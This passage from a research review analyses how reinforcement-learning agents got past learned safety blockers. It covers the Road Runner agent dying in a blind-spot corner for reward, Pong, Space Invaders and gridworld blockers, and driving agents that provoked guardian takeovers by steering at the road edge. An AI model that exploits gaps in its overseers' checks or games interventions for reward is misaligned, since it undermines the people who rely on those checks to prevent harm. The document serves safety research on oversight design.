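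Comparing episodes from the same stage of training is better than comparing across stages. An improving agent earns more reward over time, and it may reach unfamiliar places where the blocker makes more mistakes. Reward and deaths would then rise together even if each death lowered the agent's score. Any such comparison is unreliable while missed deaths are rare, because a few lucky episodes can change the sign of the covariance.

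A more serious difficulty is that the blocker cannot count the catastrophes it misses, so someone else has to. Atari games keep track of lives, so the researchers knew about every death. Outside a game, a catastrophe may be as hard to recognise afterwards as beforehand, and an unexplained jump in reward may then be the only sign of it.

### Random search, bad labels or distribution shift

Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a classifier give the wrong answer. This is a reasonable description of the result, but it could suggest that the agent targeted the classifier more directly than it did. The agent searched by ordinary trial and error, with no access to the classifier's internal workings, and it did not see the same picture, since its own input was a smaller greyscale image.

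The corner death also differs from the best-known adversarial examples, in which a researcher changes an image so slightly that a person would barely notice. A person can easily tell a bird in the top right corner from a bird on the road. Any classifier trained on too few examples of that position might have made the same mistake.

The researchers write only that the position "presumably" fooled the classifier, and they do not give the scores it assigned to those frames. Another explanation is possible, because the blocker never refuses the lowest-scoring action. If the bird waits in a corner until the Coyote is almost touching it, there may be no safe action left. The classifier could then correctly rate every action as catastrophic, and the blocker would still have to allow one of them. An agent that learned to propose that action straight away would die without being penalized.

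The label corrections are the best evidence about where the gap came from. Twenty minutes of corrections removed 95% of the deaths, so labeling mistakes were probably a large part of the problem. However, retraining can change a network's errors even when the labels stay the same, and Saunders and colleagues do not report a comparison with a network retrained on the uncorrected labels. They also do not say whether the agent tried the corner again and the retrained blocker stopped it. Bad labels alone cannot explain the timing, because the blocker had the same faults from the first frame it supervised, yet the agent rarely died until it had played for 16 million frames.

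Distribution shift can explain the delay, since the labelled frames came from an untrained agent, and it may also explain why the death rate spiked earlier in the run. But an agent that had merely wandered into the corner and lost points by dying there would have learned to stay away. An agent can get better at the game without waiting for the Coyote, and the extra reward is the obvious reason this one kept waiting.

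These explanations are compatible. Faulty or missing labels probably created the gap, and the agent found it through random exploration and returned to it because doing so was rewarded. In preliminary experiments with an even earlier version of the blocker, the agent found different deaths that the blocker missed, so the problem was not limited to one set of labels.

A researcher could rerun the training with the same faulty blocker but without the points that the agent earns after a missed death. If the agent then stopped going to the corner, reward would have been the cause. The classifier's scores for the corner frames would show whether it failed to detect the danger or detected it but had to let an action through.

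### The nearest unblocked strategy

The researchers have also called the corner death an example of a *nearest unblocked strategy*. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a system whose best option is *X* and whose designers add a penalty intended to exclude everything like *X*. The system's next-best option may then be *X′*, the option most similar to *X* that does not trigger the penalty. In Road Runner, *X* is the usual score exploit and *X′* is the death in the corner.

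*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour was probably very rewarding. A close variant is therefore likely to be rewarding too, and may be just as dangerous. This is especially clear in Road Runner, where the extra points come from repeating Level 1 and depend little on how the bird dies. Any death at the right moment should earn about the same, so blocking one kind of death leaves the others just as rewarding.

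"Nearest" is a loose description here, because nobody measured how similar the corner death was to the original exploit, and the agent needed 16 million frames to find it. A learning agent adopts whichever profitable variant it happens to try and can repeat, and that may not be the most similar one.

Another approach is to remove what the agent gains by dying. *First return, then explore* did this for the version of its agent that sacrificed lives, by ending the episode at the first death. The aim was to get around a bug that kept an agent on its last life from reaching the next level, but the change also removed any gain from dying. Saunders and colleagues were already counting every death, so they could have done something similar by adding a penalty after each death the blocker missed. This would have made *D* negative for all exploits of this kind, including those nobody had thought of.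 The penalty would not have prevented the first such death, and the comparison agent's results suggest that some deaths would have continued, but the agent would no longer have had a reason to seek them out.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a hand-written check that combines blocking with removing the payoff. While exploring Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's search program found a bug that let it trade a key for points, fetch another key and repeat this indefinitely. The check ends a line of exploration when the screen shows the room with the bug, the last four frames show the jump that triggers it, and the agent has just gained points. It allows harmless visits to the room, but it covers only this one bug, which the researchers already knew about.

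Human overseers can also leave more room for error. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides about the same project, Evans suggests blocking well before an action becomes dangerous. He expects this to help with human mistakes and thinks it may make the rule easier for the classifier to learn. In Road Runner, the overseers could have kept the bird well away from the Coyote, and a classifier trained on those decisions would have had several chances to block the agent before the bird was trapped. But the agent would have had less freedom to play, and Evans does not report testing the idea.

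Saunders later said in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that if an agent does not meet some situations until late in training, a person must either watch the whole time or come back when something new happens. Watching the first 16 million frames at the overseers' pace of about 0.8 seconds per frame would take almost 150 days without a break. Calling the person back requires a program that can recognise an unfamiliar situation. That program could also miss some situations, and the agent would have the same incentive to find them.

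### What one game can establish

The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a learned blocker, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens or how long it takes. The published plot for the first blocker marks a single moment at which the agent learned the exploit, so it appears to come from one run. If the agent had been equally likely to discover the exploit at any frame, one discovery after 16 million frames would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average wait of about 4 million to 630 million frames. Another run with the same blocker might have ended without the agent finding the exploit.

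The catastrophe was also artificial, and the agent's reward for it came from a quirk in how the video game restarts after a death. Most real accidents do not reward whoever causes them. The result is most relevant where they do, for example where a dangerous shortcut saves time or an episode continues normally after the harm.

The Road Runner result is also less prominent than it might be. The short version of the work that Saunders and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders, where the blocker succeeded, and omits its failure in Road Runner.

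No one appears to have published a replication of the Road Runner run, but later researchers have put other kinds of blocker on Atari agents. Giacobbe and Kroening used the game emulator to look a few steps ahead. They added their blocker to agents that had already finished training, so those agents could not learn its weaknesses. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, came closer to the original conditions. Their blocker was active during training and used a learned model of the game to predict whether the agent was heading for a violation. It reduced violations on a small set of games, but the researchers call these results preliminary, and an overall reduction does not show whether the agent was exploiting the violations that remained.

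*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, some of which broke constraints that the developers had thought secure. These accounts make the Road Runner result seem less unusual. But the researchers chose them because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how many agents trained under similar constraints never got around those constraints.

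## Pong, Space Invaders and gridworlds: blockers where the catastrophe earned nothing

In Road Runner, a death the blocker missed earned the agent extra points. Saunders and colleagues used the same human intervention scheme in two other Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, where a missed catastrophe earned little or nothing. The learned blocker missed no catastrophes in either game. But those catastrophes were also far easier to recognise, so the lack of reward may not explain the blocker's success. In a later experiment in a gridworld, a simple environment laid out like a chessboard, a blocker missed many catastrophes even though they appear to have earned the agent nothing.

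### Two games without a miss

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. Saunders and colleagues marked off a zone at the bottom and treated any entry by the paddle as a catastrophe. Ordinary Pong gives no reward or penalty for entering that zone, though an entry the blocker missed might occasionally have saved a point by letting the paddle reach a low ball.

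In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind defensive barriers, and shooting a barrier counted as the catastrophe. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the agent may have had an incentive to do this, because a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. But the agent did not appear to pursue that incentive, and blocking these shots did not lower its score.

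Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, while agents under the blocker caused none and still learned to play well. According to Evans, the Pong test ran for ten million frames.

That result is strong evidence that the per-frame miss rate was low, probably below three in ten million. It is weaker evidence about the false-negative rate, the share of attempted catastrophes that the blocker missed, because the agent rarely attempted one after it learned to stay out of the zone, at about 200,000 frames. At the published rate of about one attempt per 100,000 frames, the agent would have made roughly 100 attempts in the rest of the ten million frames. Catching all 100 rules out only false-negative rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. A blocker that missed one in a thousand of these late attempts would still have had about a 90% chance of catching them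 all.

Evans's slides, which include an earlier draft of the paper, give an attempt rate of one in 10,000 frames. That would mean about 1,000 late attempts and a limit of 0.3%. The published rate is more consistent with the 0.012 attempts per episode that Saunders and colleagues also report, since an episode lasts about 1,000 frames.

### Why a few labels were enough

The Pong blocker was a very small network, with four filters in each of its two image-processing layers, and it learned from 120 labelled catastrophes. Evans ran it on every frame of one game and plotted its output against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. The human overseers had always stopped the paddle at a distance of about 20 on the plot's scale, so the training data contained nothing closer. The blocker stopped downward moves just above 20 and allowed most of them beyond 23. Below 20, it still stopped every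 downward move, though with less confidence, and it needlessly stopped most upward moves too.

So the blocker needed only the paddle's height and the direction of the proposed move to classify it. As the agent improved, the ball and the opponent may have appeared in new positions, but these did not affect whether a move was catastrophic. The paddle also had to cross the same narrow band on every trip into the zone, and the overseers had labelled that band thoroughly. In Road Runner, by contrast, the Coyote could catch the bird in many parts of the screen.

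Space Invaders was less straightforward. The agent starts on the left, and once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had not been penalised. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting examples of it shooting those two barriers would have taken about 70 hours of labelling. They instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, and returned to the normal start once the labelling was done.

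Without that change, the overseers might have handed over to a blocker trained on shots at only one of the three barriers. A held-out test drawn from the same episodes would not have revealed the problem. The absence of catastrophes in Space Invaders therefore depended partly on people noticing where the agent had stopped going.

### The agent trained to seek the forbidden zone

The Pong blocker had learned from one agent's mistakes, so Saunders and colleagues also tested it on others. Some used the original agent's learning algorithm (A3C, which adjusts the policy directly) with different networks and settings. One used Double DQN, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best. Another, a "catastrophe loving" agent, had first trained on a modified version of Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe these agents attempted,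 and they still mastered the game.

The catastrophe-loving agent's usefulness as evidence depends on whether it was still being rewarded for catastrophes while the blocker was on. Saunders and colleagues write only that it was "previously trained" with this reward, and Evans writes that it "had previously received" the rewards. The most natural reading is that the reward had stopped.

In that case, the agent began with a habit of entering the zone but no longer had a reason to. Each blocked attempt brought a penalty, and an attempt the blocker missed would have earned nothing, so training would have weakened the habit. The test would still be useful because it would quickly give the blocker many attempts to handle. If, for illustration, the agent tried to enter on one frame in ten, it would make 100 attempts in a single game, about as many as the ordinary agent made in ten million frames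 after it had learned to avoid the zone. But because the agent had learned to enter without a blocker, it would probably have moved straight down, the move the blocker recognised best.

The test was much stronger if the reward continued, because the agent would then have been rewarded for any entry the blocker missed and could have learned to repeat it. Even then, the agent would have needed time to find such an entry. The Road Runner agent took 16 million frames to find its exploit, and Saunders and colleagues do not report how long the catastrophe-loving agent played. They describe the blocker as "robust to adversarial agents", but this test cannot support that claim unless the reward continued.

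### Why the agent kept trying

The ordinary Pong agent kept attempting to enter the zone long after it had mastered the game, although every attempt brought a penalty. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about situations that no longer appear in its training data. (The name has nothing to do with the catastrophes a blocker is meant to stop.)

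The idea comes from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016). An agent that learns to avoid a catastrophe stops producing examples of it, and the old examples become a tiny share of the data or disappear. Each further update changes the whole network, so the agent's estimate for the catastrophic action can drift without new examples to correct it. Eventually the agent tries the action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. An agent that stores a separate value for each state in a table does not have this problem.

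Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a game in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The right policy is to turn back near the top. An agent using DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates action values with a neural network, learned this quickly. With more training, it forgot this and always walked uphill.

To test the explanation in Pong, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the trained agent attempted a catastrophe under four conditions. They either let learning continue or set the learning rate (the size of each update) to zero, and the agent either chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable action.

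| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Attempts stopped only when the agent was deterministic and no longer learning. Stopping only the learning cut them to a quarter. Making the agent deterministic while it was still learning made them more than six times as frequent, possibly because such an agent takes the wrong action every time its network rates that action highest. Random choice therefore cannot be the main reason for the attempts.

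The researchers also found that, after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3. Evans adds that the probability was mostly near the bottom of that range but periodically rose until the agent attempted a catastrophe, which is consistent with the agent forgetting and relearning. The wide range also makes the zero in the table less reliable, because an agent frozen while the probability is low will make few attempts, and Saunders and colleagues do not report how many moments in training they sampled.

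Later work suggests another possible cause. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a single update to an Atari agent often changes its preferred action in a large share of states. Late in Pong training, when the agent's play was arguably already optimal, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. These changes continued when the researchers kept the distribution of training data fixed, so they did not depend on old examples disappearing. However, these agents estimated action values, whereas the Pong agent in the table adjusted its policy directly.

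Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes to the agent more often than other experiences. This should have helped if the only problem was a lack of examples, but it did no better than the ordinary algorithm. Forgetting remains a good explanation of the Pong results, though it may not be the only one. Either way, the agent kept trying to enter the zone because it was still learning, not because it was rewarded for doing so.

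The blocker therefore has to stay on for as long as the agent is learning, even after a long period of good behaviour. Saunders and colleagues point out that their blocker does not forget as the agent does, because it stays fixed once it takes over. But the agent also explores through its continued attempts. Roughly 100 late attempts in Pong found no gap in the blocker, but in a game where catastrophes earned reward, a single one that the blocker missed could be enough for training to start reinforcing the behaviour.

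### A gridworld blocker that missed often

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the human labelling the scheme needs. One of their two test environments was Island Navigation, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent crosses a small island to reach a goal without stepping into the water. In these gridworlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses one point per step, and has at most 100 steps per episode.

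In Island Navigation, falling into the water does not normally earn the agent any reward, unlike dying in Road Runner. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* notes that the agent's reward in Island Navigation is the same as the measure of safety. In the version that *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes, entering the water brings a heavy penalty and ends the episode.

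Prakash and colleagues compared two ways of training an agent. One agent learned by plain policy gradient for 1,200 episodes. The hybrid agent first built a model of the environment and used it to plan for 200 episodes, then learned by policy gradient for the remaining 1,000, starting from the successful routes it had already found. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to the first 1,000 steps, then a classifier trained on those decisions took over. The researchers trained a separate blocker on each agent's data and reported its recall on held-out examples, meaning the share of dangerous moves it caught.

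If the false-negative rate were fixed and the agents attempted as many dangerous moves with a blocker as without one, these test results would give a simple forecast.

| Agent | Catastrophes without a blocker | Held-out recall | Forecast with a blocker | Catastrophes with a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 188 | 96% | about 8 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 100 | 100% | 0 | 22 |

The policy-gradient agent's blocker had 96% recall in its test, but it reduced the total number of catastrophes by only 16%, letting through about 20 times as many as forecast. The hybrid agent's blocker did much better, but it missed 22 catastrophes after missing none in its test.

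Blocked agents may simply have tried to enter the water more often. Without a blocker, the first step into the water ends the episode, so the agent can make at most one attempt per episode, while a blocked agent survives and can try again. Prakash and colleagues write that a blocked agent had to choose another action, and they do not mention a penalty, so the agent may have learned little from being stopped. At a false-negative rate of 4%, the blocker would miss 157 attempts if the agent made about 3,900, or a little over three per episode, which is possible in episodes of up to 100 steps.

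A higher attempt rate cannot explain the hybrid agent's 22 misses if its blocker's true false-negative rate was zero. But the researchers do not give the size of the test set. If it contained 100 dangerous moves and the blocker caught all of them, the true rate could have been as high as 3%, and about 730 attempts would then produce 22 misses. In the same series of tests, this kind of blocker had 100% recall with 500 labelled steps, 92% with 750 and 100% again with 1,000. This variation suggests that small samples or chance in training affected the results.

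The misses may also have been concentrated in a few places. A grid of at most 10 by 10 cells has at most 400 combinations of position and move, and only those at the water's edge are dangerous. A classifier that misses one of 25 dangerous moves can score 96% in a test that covers them equally and still fail every time the agent makes that one move. If the move is close to the usual route, the agent may make it often, even though it is never rewarded for it.

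False alarms could have made this worse. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about half of the test examples were dangerous. On that basis, the policy-gradient agent's blocker wrongly stopped about 40% of safe moves, and the hybrid agent's blocker about 22%. If an agent at the shore chooses at random among three safe moves and one dangerous move that the blocker misses, it steps into the water a quarter of the time. If the blocker also wrongly forbids two of the safe moves, the agent steps into the water half the time.

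Prakash and colleagues do not break the catastrophes down by cause, position or number of attempts, so we cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right. They acknowledge that a blocker is especially likely to fail in states the agent has not encountered before. The results show that a developer who relies on a held-out figure can badly misjudge a training run, but they do not show that the agent exploited the blocker's errors.

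They do not completely rule it out either. An agent that wanders for all 100 steps loses 100 points. One that falls into the water after five steps loses five points plus the penalty for entering, so it scores higher if that penalty is less than 95 points. Prakash and colleagues do not state the penalty, and their policy-gradient agent never reached the best possible score. Falling in early could therefore have scored better than wandering while the agent was still bad at finding the goal, although nothing they report suggests that it learned to do so.

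### Ease of recognition and reward

A blocker has a larger blind spot when catastrophes are harder to recognise, and training is more likely to draw the agent towards that blind spot when a catastrophe earns the agent reward. In Island Navigation, the blocker had a substantial blind spot, and the agents caused many catastrophes even though there was no obvious reward for reaching it. A high number of catastrophes is therefore not enough to show that an agent is exploiting the blocker's errors.

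The blocker in Pong may have had no gap for any agent to find, so the clean record there does not show that an agent without an incentive is safe. Comparing Space Invaders with Road Runner also makes it hard to isolate the effect of reward. Both blockers had the same network design and were trained on cleaned labels, but the Space Invaders blocker could always make an action safe by removing the command to fire, while the Road Runner blocker always had to allow the action it rated least dangerous. The runs may also have differed in length. The Space Invaders agent reached its final level of performance after five million frames, less than a third of the time the Road Runner agent took to find its exploit.

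Results from Lipton and colleagues hint that reward matters separately from recognizing a catastrophe. They trained a "fear model" to predict when a catastrophe was near and reduced the agent's reward accordingly, without blocking any actions. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agent with the fear model scored more and died less often than the ordinary agent. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, it scored more but died about as often. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to trade deaths for points, though they did not test this.

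A cleaner experiment would keep the Pong blocker and change only the reward. One group of agents would earn points for every entry into the zone that the blocker missed, and another would earn nothing. If the blocker stopped every attempt by both groups over a long run, its reliability would not depend on agents having no incentive to get past it. The comparison could then be repeated with a blocker built to allow entries when the ball is in one corner, to see what reward does when there is a gap. Saunders and colleagues would have come close to running the first test if they had kept the catastrophe-loving agent's reward on.

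## Driving simulators: agents that provoked the guardian into taking over

Unlike the Road Runner agent, agents in driving simulators learned to gain reward from dangerous actions that their overseers caught. These overseers were guardians, which are blockers that take control and drive the car until the danger has passed. If the guardian drives well and the learning algorithm credits the agent with the result, the agent can get more reward by steering toward danger than by driving properly.

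### How a correct takeover can pay

When the Atari blockers stopped an action, the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. A driving guardian, by contrast, may drive for hundreds of steps while the agent keeps receiving reward for the car's progress. Suppose an agent earns 100 points per episode driving alone, and 390 when the guardian does all the driving. The agent then gains *D* = 290 points by provoking a takeover at the start, even though the guardian has made no mistake.

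Training therefore raises the attempt rate. It can do so quickly because an agent early in training already triggers the guardian constantly, so it does not have to search for a rare exploit. If provocation starts at 10% of episodes and *kD* is 0.01, the replicator equation predicts that it will reach 50% in about 220 updates, compared with 1,380 if it starts at one in a million.

The more often an agent attempts dangerous actions, the more of them get past the guardian, even if the guardian's error rate per attempt stays the same. A guardian that misses one dangerous action in 1,000 lets through one per million steps if the agent attempts one every 1,000 steps, and 500 per million if the agent attempts one every other step.

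### A program as guardian

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used a trained driving program, the expert, as the guardian. Their agent learned in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts. It earned reward for progress along the route and 20 points for arriving. After training on 100 scenes, it drove in 50 new ones without the guardian. The expert itself reached the destination in 86% of test episodes, with an average return (total reward) of 392.

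The guardian did not try to predict crashes. It compared each proposed action with what the expert would do:

executed action = *a* if *E*(*a*|*s*) ≥ *η*, and an action drawn from the expert otherwise

Here *E*(*a*|*s*) is the expert's probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* (strictly a probability density, because steering is continuous). The confidence level *η* sets how unusual an action must be before the guardian intervenes. At *η* = 0 the guardian never intervenes, and as *η* rises the agent has less room to explore. Test performance fell as *η* rose above 0.05.

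Peng and colleagues expected the agent to abuse this arrangement, so they limited the number of interventions. The agent maximised

return − *λ* × (interventions − *C*)

where *C* was 20 interventions per episode, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps. The penalty *λ* rises when interventions exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it. A simple update makes *λ* overshoot and oscillate, so the researchers used a PID controller, which responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing.

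The penalty needs to be adjustable because *D* changes as the agent learns. In the example above, if the guardian drives for 500 steps per episode, provoking it stops benefiting the agent once *λ* exceeds 290/500, or 0.58 points per step. When the agent can earn 380 points by itself, a penalty just above 0.02 is enough. A fixed penalty set for the first stage would be nearly 30 times too large later, and might discourage the agent from trying anything the expert would not do.

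The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Test return | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 388 | 0.85 |
| No limit on interventions | 38 | 0.00 |
| Limit without the PID controller | 339 | 0.67 |
| Limit, but no driving reward | 380 | 0.79 |

Without the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent, and the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. Nobody took over during the tests, so the agent left the road every time. Peng and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, and the success rate was always zero.

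### A person as guardian

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) replaced the expert program with a person at a steering wheel. The simulator gave the agent no reward. Whenever the person took over, the algorithm raised the estimated value of the person's action and lowered that of the agent's. It then passed these values back to earlier situations. Apart from a bonus for varied behaviour, takeovers were the only source of value, so the algorithm could come to assign a high value to situations that usually led to one.

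With the full method, the agent learned in about 50 minutes to complete 83% of the test routes, and the person drove for about 8,300 of the 30,000 training steps. When takeovers carried no penalty, the agent again drove straight at the road's edge and completed none of the routes.

The human guardian did not prevent every accident. Training produced about 30 safety violations, compared with about 2,800 for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that trained for a million steps and reached a similar success rate. The guarded agent had about one violation per 1,000 steps and the ordinary agent about 2.8, so most of the reduction came from learning in fewer steps. The per-step comparison may slightly understate the guardian's effect, because the ordinary agent's average may include long stretches of competent driving late in training.

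### The parked car

Li and colleagues penalized the agent at the first step of each takeover. With a constant penalty of 1, the agent never left its starting point in the tests. They attribute this to people reacting late. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and the penalty then falls on the correction. Penalizing both good and bad driving makes it hard for the agent to learn the difference.

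They therefore made the penalty depend on how much the two actions differed:

penalty = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's

If an action is a pair of numbers for steering and throttle, with braking as negative throttle, the penalty is zero when the agent and the human do the same thing and 2 when the agent accelerates straight ahead while the human brakes. The penalty is small if the agent was already correcting its mistake. But the formula compares only the directions of the two actions, so it does not penalize an agent at full throttle if the human takes over and accelerates gently in the same direction.

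In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) added a second penalty to the method, for disrupting the traffic behind the car, and repeated both tests.

| Study | Guardian | Success, full method | Success, free takeovers | Success, constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Program | 0.85 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| 2022 | Person | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2024 | Person | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

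The two human studies are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Each tested free takeovers and constant penalties only once, with one person as the guardian. The 2024 results are also surprisingly close to those of 2022. In a further test with less frequent intervention, both papers report a success rate of 0.397, with returns of 220 and 219. Li and colleagues' success rate varied by about 0.04 between repeated runs of the same method, so two separate runs with different people would normally differ by more. The 2024 tests therefore cannot safely be counted as a fully independent replication. The result for free takeovers rests mainly on the five runs with the expert program.

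A constant penalty cannot fully explain why the car parked. The 2021 method also applied the same penalty to every intervention at a given time, and its agent still learned to drive, even with the driving reward removed. Its guardian was an expert program that had no reaction delay and rejected any action it was unlikely to take itself. If the expert rarely stopped on an open road, parking there would have triggered an intervention.

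Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) generalize this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. If a guardian steps in whenever the agent departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids all interventions. If it steps in for just one bad action in one state, many policies avoid interventions, and many of those are useless. They measure how informative a guardian is by the largest difference in true reward among the policies that trigger it least. A small difference means avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task.

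A simulated spacecraft illustrates the problem. Its overseer triggers an emergency stop if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid interventions hovered away from the ground and never landed, much as a driving agent can avoid interventions by staying parked.

The proposed remedy uses an earlier policy that already has some skill. At each step, training penalizes the agent for its probability of triggering an intervention and adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the earlier policy. An agent that gives up on landing is then penalized for abandoning what it could already do. In experiments, this gave more consistent improvement than avoiding interventions alone, especially when the interventions were rare or uninformative. However, if the earlier policy hardly moves the car, staying close to it will not teach the agent to drive.

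Penalising takeovers remains an established technique. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robot-training system, gives most of the guardian's work to a second learning program, which decides when to intervene and when to hand back control, and keeps a person as a backup. Both programs learn at the same time, so an error rate measured at one stage could go out of date when either program changes.

### Why the harm appears when the guardian leaves

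With a good guardian, an agent that cannot drive can look competent throughout training. Peng and colleagues report that their agent had an expert-level success rate from the start of training because the guardian kept taking over. A developer who watched only training success or crashes could not have told whether the agent was learning to drive or relying on the guardian.

Unlike the deaths that the blocker missed in Road Runner, provoked takeovers appear in the log of blocked actions. If the takeover rate stays high or rises when the agent should be improving, the agent may be provoking the guardian.

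Removing the guardian raises the false-negative rate to 100%, so every catastrophe the agent attempts will happen. The trained Pong agent attempted one once in 100,000 steps, so running it without a guardian might be tolerable for a short time, but an agent that relies on constant takeovers will fail almost immediately.

Agents can depend on a guardian even if takeovers bring no extra reward. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with a filter that changed unsafe moves as little as possible. They used soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that Peng and colleagues had built on. When tested without the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

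Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons why an agent trained with a safety filter may crash without it. The filter turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe move, so the agent never learns what the unsafe ones would have led to. It also prevents near-collisions, so the agent has little experience of situations that will require care. In the driving experiments, a takeover could make a dangerous action better for the agent than a safe one. The filter may only make the two look equally good, but that is enough to cause a crash once the filter is removed.

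This may also explain a puzzle about the 2021 agent. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes how several learning rules respond when an overseer overrides the agent. A method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward adapts to the overrides, so it can learn to depend on them. Q-learning estimates the value of each executed action by assuming that the agent will take the best action next, and it learns the same policy as it would with no overseer. So does a rule that assumes the overseer will allow the agent's own next action.

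The update that Peng and colleagues describe is close to the last kind, so in theory their agent should have ignored the guardian. But the theory applies to an agent with the correct value for every action, including those the guardian never allows. The driving agent could not observe the results of those actions, so it had to estimate their values with a neural network. An estimate that was too high would have stayed that way, because the guardian prevented the experience that could have corrected it. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

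The same difficulty affects a recent driving method that relies on takeovers. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains the agent to imitate the expert more strongly where the estimated value of the expert's action is higher than that of the agent's own. This avoids pointless imitation when both actions are equally good. But if the estimated value is too high for an action that the expert always blocks, the method trains the agent only weakly to change it.

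Gadipudi and colleagues address the missing experience. Their agent learns values only from moves that the filter allowed. They also construct near-collisions, compute the filter's action in each without executing it, and train the agent to copy that action. When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the trained robots had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. When each robot could observe the whole scene, three robots among four obstacles still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes.

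A developer can also keep the guardian on after training. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and deploys the agent with its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind, if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the agent learns to avoid unnecessary overrides because they interfere with its task. That incentive disappears if the override does the task better than the agent can. Keeping a human guardian on also usually defeats the purpose of training, which is to let that person stop watching.

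### A guarantee that must hold in every state

Peng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on failures during training. They assume that in every state the expert's chance of choosing an unsafe action is at most *ε*, and they discount future failures by a factor *γ* per step. Their Theorem 1 states that

expected failures ≤ *ε*/(1 − *γ*) × [1 + 1/*η* + *γK*/(1 − *γ*)]

where *K* is the largest volume of actions that the guardian accepts in any state. Suppose *ε* is 0.001, *γ* is 0.99, *η* is 0.05 and *K* is 1 (an illustrative value). The factor in front is 0.1 and the bracket is 1 + 20 + 99 = 120, so the bound is 12 expected failures. Multiplying the error rate by the discounted number of steps, which is 100, would give only 0.1.

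In the bracket, the 1 covers the expert's own mistakes, the 20 covers unsafe actions that the guardian accepts, and the 99 covers the risk that an accepted action leaves the car somewhere the expert later fails. A bound of 12 means that the theorem cannot rule out 12 failures, even with an expert that errs at most once in 1,000 actions, but it does not mean that 12 failures are likely. To bring the bound below 0.01, the expert's error rate would have to be below about one in 1.2 million.

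The second term arises because every action the guardian accepts has an expert density of at least *η*. If the unsafe accepted actions filled a volume greater than *ε*/*η*, the expert would choose unsafe actions more often than *ε* allows. Their volume is therefore at most *ε*/*η*, which is 0.02 with these numbers.

The proof then treats 0.02 as a limit on how often the agent takes such actions. This holds only if the density of the agent's policy never exceeds 1, a condition the theorem does not state. A continuous policy can have a much higher density. For example, an agent that chose actions uniformly from an unsafe region of volume 0.02, and from nowhere else, would have a density of 50 there and would fail at every step. The proof therefore does not cover an agent that concentrates on unsafe actions the guardian misses. Training would produce such an agent if those actions earned more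 reward.

This gap disappears when the list of actions is finite. The guardian accepts only actions that the expert takes at least 5% of the time. An expert that errs at most 0.1% of the time would take any unsafe action less often than that, so the guardian would reject every unsafe action. This follows only from the strong assumption that the expert errs so rarely.

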